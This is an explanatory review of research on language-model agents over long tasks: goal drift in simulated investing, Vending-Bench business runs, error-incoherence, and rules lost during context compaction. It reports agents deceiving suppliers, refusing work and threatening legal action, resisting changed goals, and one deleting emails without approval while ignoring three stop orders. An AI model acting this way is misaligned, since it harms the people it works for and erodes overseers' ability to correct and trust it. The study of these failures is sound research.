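In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of task length by building tasks with identical decision rules that differed only in how many actions they required. They found that increasing the length was enough to make training severely unstable. They attribute this to exploration, because a long successful run is hard to find by trial and error, and to credit assignment, because it is hard to tell which of many actions led to the result.

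Suppose an untrained agent gets each step right 80% of the time and earns a reward only when every step is right. It will succeed in about a third of five-step tasks but only one in 70,000 fifty-step tasks, so almost all its long attempts will earn nothing, however many steps it gets right. If one action can carry out five steps, the fifty-step task takes only ten decisions. The agent would then succeed 11% of the time, if it chose each five-step action as reliably as it had chosen a single step.

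Kim and colleagues tried such bundles and also tried breaking the overall goal into subgoals. Both methods made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Agents trained this way also did better on versions of the tasks that were longer than those in training. Kim and colleagues call this improvement horizon generalization too, but Myers and colleagues' formal definition of the term requires optimal behaviour at every length.

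#### From four steps to sixteen

Longer tasks often show the agent more information, which makes it hard to vary the number of steps alone. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, on table-processing jobs that took four actions. At each step the model saw all the tables produced so far and two possible actions, one of them correct. It completed all 20 four-action test jobs, 5 of 20 eight-action jobs, and none of 20 sixteen-action jobs. The same base model trained on sixteen-action jobs completed 17 of 20.

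Accumulating errors cannot explain this collapse. In a separate test, Nie and colleagues restored the correct state before every choice, so earlier mistakes had no effect. After the fourth step, the model trained on four-action jobs still chose correctly only 69% of the time in eight-action jobs and 50% of the time in sixteen-action jobs. Choosing randomly between the two actions would also give 50%.

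They then hid the contents of every table except those needed for the correct next action. The same model completed all 20 eight-action jobs and 18 of 20 sixteen-action jobs. Hiding the other tables gives the model a large hint, since the visible table often reveals which action is right. But the model did worse when the experimenters instead named the relevant tables and left the rest visible. Much of its trouble therefore seems to have come from having to pick out the relevant information among more tables.

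An experiment at a fixed length supports this explanation. Nie and colleagues trained models on sixteen-action jobs, showing them only the relevant tables. In each of three training runs, the models completed 50 of 50 new jobs when shown only the relevant tables and 0 of 50 when shown all the tables. Both tests had the same number of steps, so length by itself can't have caused the failure.

Not every model has this weakness. A 27-billion-parameter model with no training on these jobs completed 16 of 20 sixteen-action jobs when everything was visible. The pattern also differed in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, where Nie and colleagues found that training on a reduced view improved the choice of actions in both views.

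### Errors that lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's error rate stays constant over a long run. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned a number to each word in a set of five-letter words. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The experimenters supplied the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

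If a model got each step right 99% of the time, half of its runs would still be perfect after about 69 steps. At 99.9%, half would still be perfect after about 693, so a small gain in accuracy makes much longer runs possible. The models Sinha and colleagues tested did not keep a constant accuracy. Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half its runs were still perfect by turn 15. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it already had, so the decline wasn't just earlier mistakes carried forward.

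The longer text might have confused the models, or their earlier mistakes might have made new ones more likely. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen proportion of errors. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, keeping the length of the history fixed.

Both explanations were partly right. Smaller models lost accuracy even when every earlier answer was correct. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect in that case, but they too made more mistakes as the share of wrong answers in their history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Language models learn mainly by predicting how a text continues, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

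A simple hypothetical formula shows how far this departs from a constant rate. Suppose that a model errs on 1% of turns when its history is clean, and that the chance rises with *e*, the share of earlier turns that were wrong:

$$\text{chance of error} = 0.01 + 0.9\,e.$$

The average error rate then climbs slowly from 1% towards 10%, where the chance of error equals the share of errors already in the history. Individual runs would vary widely, because an early mistake makes up a large share of a short history. Wang and colleagues found that failed runs typically go wrong early. That would fit this process, but errors that simply carry forward would also explain it.

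Reasoning removed the effect in the models Sinha and colleagues tested. When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern. They also received no record of their earlier reasoning and did not refer back to their previous answers. For models that didn't reason, deleting old history reduced the effect, but asking them to check their work did not fully remove it.

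Most leading models now reason before answering, so self-conditioning may be less of a problem than it was in 2025. But Sinha and colleagues also found it in agents on more realistic tasks, including online shopping. An agent that broke a rule once might be more likely to break it again simply by continuing its own pattern, and an observer who saw violations become more frequent could easily conclude that the agent had adopted a different goal. Giving the agent an equally long history without violations would help to distinguish self-conditioning from a change of goal.

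### A grid world that separates goal from skill

Most of these experiments measure whether an agent succeeds, but not what it was trying to do when it failed. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to move one step at a time to a marked square in a grid shown in full as text. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from completely open to maze-like.

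The share of moves that lay on a shortest route fell as the grids grew:

| Grid size | Correct moves |
|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% |

More walls also made the agent less accurate. It made no mistakes on open grids of any size, but only 66.6% of its moves were correct in the most maze-like grids. Once Arghal and colleagues took size and walls into account, distance to the goal mattered much less and had a significant effect only in the larger grids. The agent's difficulty therefore came more from the complexity of the whole grid than from the number of steps left.

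The researchers then rotated and reflected the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect. This makes some proxies unlikely, such as the cheese-seeking mouse's preference for one corner, because rotating the grid would have exposed it. The results are what we would expect if the agent was pursuing the marked square, but they don't prove that it was.

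#### The useless key

Arghal and colleagues also placed a key in some of the grids. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the agent collected it, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key.

The second figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Every step in an open grid takes the agent either nearer to the key or further from it, so many mistaken moves would head towards the key by chance. The agent also made few mistakes. About 97% of its moves were correct, and it reached the goal in 98.9% of runs. In another test, the agent could choose between two equally short routes, only one of which had a key on it. It picked up the key in 67% of runs, whereas an agent with no preference would have done so in about half.

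The agent in Keys and Chests earned rewards only for opening chests, but it sought useless keys because picking up a key in training had nearly always led to such a reward. In Arghal and colleagues' experiments, the prompt stated the goal, and they suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, an association from training occasionally led the model away from the stated goal. This is the best hint of a second goal in their experiments, but it doesn't show that keys become more attractive as the route gets longer, because they compared grids with and without a key, not small grids with large ones.

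#### Reading a map from the network

An agent that misjudges where the goal is may make a wrong move while still trying to reach it. To investigate this, Arghal and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to predict what occupied each square of the grid from the agent's activations, the numbers its network computes internally.

The best probes recovered a rough map of the grid, identifying about 70% of squares correctly. Their best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were each less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. They recovered the walls less well. After the model had reasoned about its move, the map was harder to recover, but another probe could predict the next move more accurately. Reasoning may shift the network from representing the whole grid towards choosing the next step.

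The experimenters then calculated the best moves on the recovered maps. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered one. They take this as evidence that many of the agent's mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

Some of that agreement could be accidental. Agreement was highest, at 88%, on grids with few walls, where two of the four possible moves are often equally good. It was 37% on the most maze-like grids, where usually only one move is right. The agreement also leaves a large share of the mistakes unexplained.

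Recovering a map from the model's activations doesn't prove that the model uses it. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing some activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choice of move changed only when they replaced activations in every layer. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had found the map, had no effect. The probes support the view that the agent kept trying to reach the marked square but lost track of its surroundings, though the causal evidence is weak.

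### When the goal counts for less

The failures on longer routes and chains look like lost skill. Tong and colleagues' models can't join routes they have already learned, and Motwani and colleagues' model has trouble carrying answers forward. Nie and colleagues' model chooses almost at random when more tables are visible. None of these results identifies another objective that the wrong answers serve. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires such an objective, even when a little more training would fix the failure.

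The clearest hint of a change in the goal itself comes from the opposite experiment, training on distant goals and testing on near ones. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) studied simulated robots that learn from recordings. A common method picks a later state from a recorded run and trains the policy as though reaching that state had been the goal.

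The further ahead that state lies, the less it reveals about the action to take now. Suppose a robot has to put three objects in their places. The final arrangement doesn't show which object it moved first, because all six possible orders end the same way. The state just after the first move does show this. In general, if *A* is the current action, *S* the current state and *G*ₖ the state *k* steps later, then

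$$I(A; G_{k'} \mid S) \le I(A; G_k \mid S) \quad \text{whenever } k' > k,$$

where *I* measures how much knowing the later state reduces uncertainty about the action. A policy trained mostly on distant goals can therefore do fairly well by looking at the current state and doing what the recorded robot usually did there.

To test this, Zhou and colleagues used a planner that knew the best route and gave each policy a series of nearby subgoals, always the same distance ahead, so the task was equally hard for all of them. Policies trained by imitation did much worse if their training goals had been distant, even though the test goals were close. Policies trained by reinforcement learning were less affected by this, probably because they also learned how valuable each action was for reaching the goal.

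Zhou and colleagues also measured how much a policy's action changed when the goal or the current state changed slightly. After training on more distant goals, both kinds of policy responded relatively less to the goal and more to the state, even when the goal was close. They performed better across 16 simulated tasks when trained to copy how a policy taught only on nearby goals responded to the state. This suggests that the relatively weaker response to the goal was at least part of what had limited their performance.

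A policy like this falls back on habit, and the goal it is given has less effect on its behavior. Unlike the CoinRun agent, it hasn't acquired a rival goal. The result also complicates the usual remedy of training on longer tasks. Longer episodes fixed the problem in the shield-collecting agents, but 80-step routes harmed Tong and colleagues' models. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes agents that, after training on longer runs, kept working on tasks they had already solved. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, policies could still do well when trained on some distant goals if most of their training goals were near.

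## Language-model agents holding an assigned goal through long runs

The robots that Zhou and colleagues trained on distant goals came to respond less to the goal they received. Similarly, a language-model agent can gradually depart from its assigned goal during a single run, without further training. This is called goal drift. The agent usually receives its goal as a sentence or two in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its text, and its actions and their results accumulate below. In the main experiments on drift, the agent can still read the goal throughout, so it hasn't lost the instruction, as can happen when software replaces old history with a summary.

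### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each step represented one quarter, in which the agent read the latest prices and messages and bought or sold shares. The system prompt assigned the agent a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it held. The researchers divided the stocks between those that served this goal and those that served a rival goal, such as profit, so the agent could not spend the same money on both.

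In one version, the agent spent 30 quarters under pressure from news of competitors doing better, emails from unhappy stakeholders, and distracting technical questions. Once it began buying the wrong stocks, it also received articles praising the fund's strategy. None of these messages contained an instruction to change its goal. The most effective ones were appeals to the helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty that developers train into models, such as the argument that higher profits would help pension funds.

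In another version, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit first, as a step towards cutting emissions, and to return to emissions once the fund had reached a certain size. The experimenters fixed when the fund would reach that size, from 2 to 64 quarters into the run, or about 3,000 to 91,000 tokens. They then scored the next ten quarters. All four models could read at least 128,000 tokens at once.

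#### Scoring action and inaction

The score compares each run with a baseline run, in which the same model pursues the same goal with no pressure and no earlier holdings. Let φ be the share of the available money that the agent invests in stocks that serve its goal. Let ψ be the share of its portfolio that is still in the wrong stocks at the end. Then

$$\text{drift by action} = \max(0,\ \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{run}}), \qquad \text{drift by inaction} = \max(0,\ \psi_{\text{run}} - \psi_{\text{baseline}}).$$

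An agent that invests 80% of its money correctly in the baseline and 60% under pressure has drifted by 0.2. Subtracting the baseline avoids counting mistakes the agent would have made anyway as drift. The inaction score applies only after a temporary goal, when the agent starts the scored period with a portfolio full of the wrong stocks and is told to sell them. Arike and colleagues averaged the scores over 20 runs.

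#### Results by model

When the system prompt only stated the goal, every model drifted under pressure. With profit as the assigned goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9 for drift by action, while the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. With emissions as the goal, all four scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding a reminder that the agent had only this goal and should ignore the other one nearly eliminated the drift.

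A couple of sentences were enough to fix this drift, so it is weak evidence that the models had acquired another goal. A human manager who received such emails every quarter might reasonably wonder whether the original instruction still applied.

The temporary goal caused more drift, even with the stronger prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters without any pressure. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought the right stocks but left more of the wrong ones unsold as the profit phase grew longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted by action in 240 runs. Its only notable inaction score, 0.72, came after 64 quarters of pursuing profit, with pressure added afterwards.

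When Arike and colleagues asked the agents at the end to state their goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always named the assigned one, even in its worst condition, where it still held many of the wrong stocks. Keeping those stocks therefore looks more like a failure to undo earlier work than the pursuit of a new objective. The other models sometimes misstated the goal. When they did so without pressure, they nearly always described a mixture of the two goals, but under pressure they sometimes named only the rival one.

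#### What in the history causes drift

Arike and colleagues tested several explanations for why drift grew with the length of the profit phase. To test length alone, they replaced the history of that phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift was much lower in almost every case. They also kept the agent's portfolio but deleted the history of how the agent had built it. Drift no longer grew with the length of the profit phase, so the larger and more complicated portfolio can't have been the cause.

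That leaves the record of the agent's own past behaviour. An agent that has bought profitable stocks for 32 quarters has 32 examples of doing so in its context, and it may continue the pattern. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, except that the earlier actions were correct when the agent took them.

A more direct test of pattern-matching gave weaker results. The experimenters replaced the agent's earlier actions with random strings and checked whether it would continue the pattern by producing nonsense. Agents did worse after seeing more of these examples, and the models most prone to drift seemed to decline most, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that outputs nonsense also gets a high drift score even if it isn't pursuing a rival goal.

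### Drift inherited from another agent

Arike and colleagues also had models continue each other's histories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted when it took over from GPT-4o mini, even after profit phases so short that it had never drifted on its own. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied this effect in newer models. They scored how the agent had divided its money at each step, so that an agent could recover from earlier drift:

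$$\text{drift} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{money in right stocks} - \text{money in wrong stocks}}{\text{total budget}}.$$

This is 0 if all the money serves the goal, 0.5 if the agent splits it evenly, and 1 if all of it serves the rival goal.

The experimenters assigned profit as the goal and applied pressure for 30 steps. GPT-4o mini drifted again, but the newer models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) showed essentially no drift. The experimenters also ran versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting.

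Menon and colleagues then gave each newer model the history of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let it continue for ten steps with the same goal and pressure. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to that goal. All these tests continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so another history might have given different results.

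A longer history made recovery harder. In a second test, GPT-4o mini pursued emissions as a temporary goal and continued for ten steps after it should have returned to profit. A newer model then took over and had ten more steps to correct the drift. GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini consistently got back to zero drift when the temporary phase had lasted 16 steps, but only GPT-5.1 did when it had lasted 32. Most of the other models named the right goal and invested new money correctly but, like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't sell the old holdings.

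Some of this may come from uncertainty about the task. When Menon and colleagues removed an explicit requirement to use the whole budget, including money already in stocks, GPT-5-mini no longer recovered fully from GPT-4o mini's drift. The other models were less sensitive to the wording.

Whether agents inherited drift also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the system prompt told agents to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to put the sickest first. The newer models recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift much better here than in the portfolio task, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably after taking over under pressure. Many readers would prefer an agent that drifted toward treating the sickest first, so a low drift score is desirable only when the assigned goal is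 good.

### A vending machine business

The stock-trading runs reached about 100,000 tokens, while Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, ran agents for about 25 million tokens. Each agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day and tried to make money from a simulated vending machine. It emailed suppliers, stocked the machine and set prices. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages. The 25 million tokens presumably include the same text many times, since the agent had to reread its recent history before each action.

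Agents in Vending-Bench could read only the most recent 30,000 tokens of their history, although they could also save notes and search them. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *The Horizon Gap* that the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can read at once and the information a system keeps for later can vary independently. Vending-Bench runs take many steps but show the agent only recent history, so they test less directly whether an agent will follow a goal that it can still read.

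Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run ended at $476 with no sales. A person who played for five hours finished with $844. Every model had runs that went badly wrong.

Most failures began with a small mistake about deliveries. A supplier's email gave an expected arrival date, and the agent tried to stock the goods that morning, before they arrived later in the day. When this failed, the agent often concluded that something serious had happened. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, noticed that the daily fee continued, and reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. It then refused to continue, saying the business no longer existed. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and threatened legal action, eventually shortening the notice it gave from 30 days to one second.

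Waiting a few hours or checking the stock again would have solved the original problem. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that 72% of the failed runs they examined contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal was consistent with its false belief that the business had closed, so its run is better evidence of a mistaken belief than of a new goal.

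#### Did a full memory cause the failures?

Backlund and Petersson measured the correlation between the day each model's 30,000-token memory filled up and the day it stopped selling. Across nine models, the correlation was only 0.167, and they concluded that a growing input could not by itself explain the failures.

The correlation is weak support for this because it depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, long before its memory would have filled on day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Even that correlation wouldn't show that a full memory causes failure, since a model that uses few messages per simulated day will tend to both fill its memory and stop selling later.

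Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a 60,000-token memory than with a smaller one. So the failures did not begin when old messages started to disappear, although working from a partial history may still have made recovery harder.

#### Later results

Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, has replaced it with *Vending-Bench 2*, in which agents run the business for a full simulated year and are scored on their final bank balance. The new version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* reported average final balances of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, $10,537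 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5.

Each agent again started with $500, so these averages suggest that current models usually keep the business going. They still make much less than the amount Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make, which is about $63,000.

The more worrying failures now concern how the agents make money. All three models that Andon Labs tested in September deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented agreed terms, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. These agents kept to the goal of making money but violated the constraint of honesty, and the bank balance doesn't show that violation.

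A low score can also be misleading. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in a test of running a vending machine for a year. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Andon Labs reported that the model knew it was in a test and remembered details from the original paper. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, placed small orders and bargained weakly. Its low rank may therefore reflect suspicion of the test more than trouble keeping a goal for a year.

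### A new goal or growing inconsistency?

An average drift score does not show whether an agent has adopted a different goal or become erratic. Suppose two agents are told to put all their money into low-emission stocks. The first puts in 60% in every run. The second puts in everything in six runs out of ten and nothing in the other four. If both put in everything in the baseline, both have an average drift score of 0.4.

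Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two cases by running a model many times on the same task and splitting its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance measures how much the results differ from run to run. Both agents above fall short by 0.4 on average, so their squared bias is 0.16. The first has no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second has a variance of 0.24, which is 60% of its total error of 0.40, so its error-incoherence is 60%.

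Hägele and colleagues applied this measure to science questions, general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They usually took at least 30 samples per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To control for difficulty, they split the answers to each science question, and the attempts at each software repair, into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate.

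The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making the networks larger reduced their bias much faster than their variance.

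They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Averaging several answers reduces variance, but an agent acting in the world can rarely undo its actions and try again.

#### Runs that fail in the same direction

*BioBlue*, by Pihlakas and colleagues (2025), gives some evidence that models can depart from an assigned goal during a long run. They gave language models long-running tasks such as keeping a quantity near a target, much as a body regulates its temperature. The models often succeeded at first, but in some runs they began to maximize the quantity and usually didn't recover. In other runs they stayed on target to the end. Pihlakas and colleagues argue that the failures systematically resemble the behaviour of a system built to maximize one thing, so a loss of coherence alone doesn't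 explain them.

Runs like these have both variance, because only some of them fail, and bias, because the failures err in the same direction. The second investor above also has both. Its error-incoherence is high, yet it put every dollar into the wrong stocks in each failed run. Someone who relied on that agent for a single run, and got one of the failures, would see it consistently pursue the wrong goal.

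#### Objections to the measure

Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it can rise while a model improves. Suppose training reduces squared bias from 0.16 to 0.01 and variance from 0.04 to 0.01. Total error falls by 90%, but error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. The blog post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* makes this objection and adds that a highly capable system could score as very incoherent and still be dangerous. It also disputes the claims about model size, noting that the errors of another model family, Gemma 3, became more consistent with size on four of five groups of questions.

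Bias can come from a lack of ability, which is the post's most useful point here. A small network that always stops short of the lowest point has a large bias, but it isn't necessarily aiming somewhere else. So we can't use bias to distinguish goal misgeneralization from capability failure. For example, a consistent mistake on a science question may just be a misconception.

In the comments on the post, one member of the research team agreed that parts of the writing had overstated the implications and suggested a narrower name for the measure, "cross-sample error-consistency". Another defended the central argument, saying that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would keep producing the same unwanted outcome, which would appear as bias, and that the link between longer tasks and inconsistent errors was very robust.

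*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions whether the link between longer reasoning and more varied answers reveals anything about the models. A short argument may support only one or two answers to a question, while a long one can make several look plausible. The link would then come from the questions themselves. Comparing short and long attempts at the same question can't rule this out.

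The bigger gap is that Hägele and colleagues compare separate runs and do not measure whether the errors within one run are consistent with each other, as one of the replies acknowledges. For goal drift, consistency within a run matters at least as much as consistency across runs. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a useful test, which is to repeat the relevant goal or safety information just before the decision that went wrong. If the agent then acts correctly, it had lost track of the goal and had not replaced it. The post's author expects this repetition to fix many failures in long runs but has not tried it.

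### When an agent should change its goal

Menon and colleagues also worry about agents that never drift from their goals. At present, a model that tried to deceive people would have trouble keeping up the deception through a long run. A model without this weakness could be more dangerous, and it might also lack corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct it or change its goal.

In one experiment, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps. The experimenters then changed the goal in its system prompt to minimizing emissions, without announcing the change, and let the agent continue for 10 more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT-5 models, both versions of Gemini and the reasoning version of Claude switched to it.

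Menon and colleagues could not tell whether the agents that failed had missed the edit or deliberately ignored it. Pattern-matching would explain the result even if the agents had no attachment to the old goal, since 15 steps of buying profitable stocks would encourage them to do it again. This habit looks like drift if the instruction stays the same, or resistance if it changes.

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift under pressure and also accepted the edited goal. But the edit appeared in the system prompt, where such models normally receive their instructions. When Menon and colleagues left the system prompt alone and put the opposite goal in a user message directly after it, both models kept the original goal in every run. This is right if the developer has the final say, but if the user was entitled to change the goal, the models were resisting correction.

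## Standing instructions lost when an agent's history is summarised

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence safety lab, asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages anyway. In posts that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue wrote that the same workflow had worked on a small "toy" inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which software replaces the older part of an agent's history with a short summary. According to Yue, the agent lost the instruction to wait during compaction.

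A screenshot shows that Yue told the agent to stop three times, at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 pm, while it kept running commands to clear out old mail. Yue then ran to the computer and shut the agent down there.

Nearly everything we know about the case comes from Yue. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* says the outlet could not independently verify what happened to the inbox, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes the compaction explanation to Yue. There may have been another cause. In replies reproduced in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after three orders to stop, since those orders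 came after compaction. One guess is that they waited in a queue while the agent finished its commands.

Compaction would explain why the agent succeeded for weeks on the toy inbox with no sign of the problem. That inbox was presumably small enough to fit within the text the model could read at once, so the instruction was always in view. Testing more inboxes of that size would not have exposed the problem.

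### What happens during compaction

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to continue a task too long for that window. After each turn, the software around the model counts the tokens used. When the count reaches a threshold, typically 90–95% of the window, the software asks the model to summarise its work, then discards the conversation and starts a new one from the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

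Each later compaction summarises the previous summary and whatever has happened since, so a rule missing from one summary stays missing from later ones unless someone repeats it or the agent finds it in a file.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that summarising shrank histories of 100,000 tokens by a factor of 182 on average. Summaries grow far less than the histories they replace. In one of the paper's tests, the average summary was 672 tokens for a 10,000-token history and 857 for a 100,000-token one. On conversations of this kind, the share of summaries that kept a user's rule reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens. With one of the better summarisers, it was 59% at 50,000 tokens and 36% at 100,000.

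In the 100,000-token histories, the same summariser also kept a larger share of rules the later they appeared: 36% from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the latest message. People usually give standing instructions at the start, where they are most likely to be lost.

### Rebuilding the inbox

Wang and colleagues also tested Yue's explanation. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, a mailbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not act until told. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the software summarised it and told the agent to continue. The researchers made 20 summaries this way and continued from each one five times, using slightly different phrases such as "Keep going", giving 100 sessions.

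The agent deleted nothing before its history was summarised, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the standing instruction and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it. These figures are rough, because only five of the 20 summaries kept the instruction.

Comparing behaviour before and after compaction also mixes two changes, because the agent had read more of the mailbox by the later stage and may have been readier to act. A second test avoids this problem by using the same summaries and mailboxes but repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent asked for confirmation but called the deletion tool at the same time, and it eventually deleted eight emails. Part of the trouble may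 be that a summary can misstate the task as well as omit the instruction. One summary described the request for suggestions as a task of deleting promotional emails and spam.

### Nine rules and seven models

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured the effect across seven models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Each of nine tasks begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. A long stretch of ordinary work follows, then a request that would break the rule. The agent has all the information it needs to carry out the request, so it can't refuse because details are missing. It must respond with a single action, which a program checks for a violation, for instance by looking for an outside address among the recipients.

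The main experiment had 1,323 episodes, with 27 for each model in each of seven conditions. Four of the conditions matter here:

| Condition | Episodes in which the agent broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Rule in full view | 0% |
| Rule given, then one compaction | 30% |
| No rule given | 47% |
| Rule re-inserted after compaction | 0% |

Agents that were never given the rule still avoided the forbidden action about half the time. A single compaction therefore moved agents nearly two-thirds of the way from perfect obedience to behaving as if they had never been given the rule. The violation rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek and Kimi-K2.5.

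Chen then checked which summaries still contained the rule. Agents broke it in none of the 90 episodes where the summary included it and in 38% of the 315 where it was missing. These episodes came from five of the models, and some were from separate tests in which the history contained deliberately misleading material. A check of 81 compaction episodes by three other models gave almost the same rates, 0% and 40%.

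A summary that omits the rule might also be worse in other ways, so this split alone doesn't prove that the omission caused the violations. Chen tested this directly with GLM-5.1. Given a summary without the rule, the model broke the rule 60% of the time. It never did so when Chen put the rule back into the same summary, or when it could read an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. Length alone therefore wasn't the cause for this model, though 5,900 tokens is short compared with the histories in the inbox experiment.

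#### Exchanging the summariser and the agent

The model that writes the summary is usually the one that acts on it. Chen separated the two roles by having each of three models act on summaries written by each of the others as well as its own. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule, with 15 episodes for each pair:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
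| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Violations depend more on the summariser than on the agent, but both matter. The average violation rate ranges from 9% to 60% across summarisers and from 29% to 55% across agents. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser rather than the agent, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

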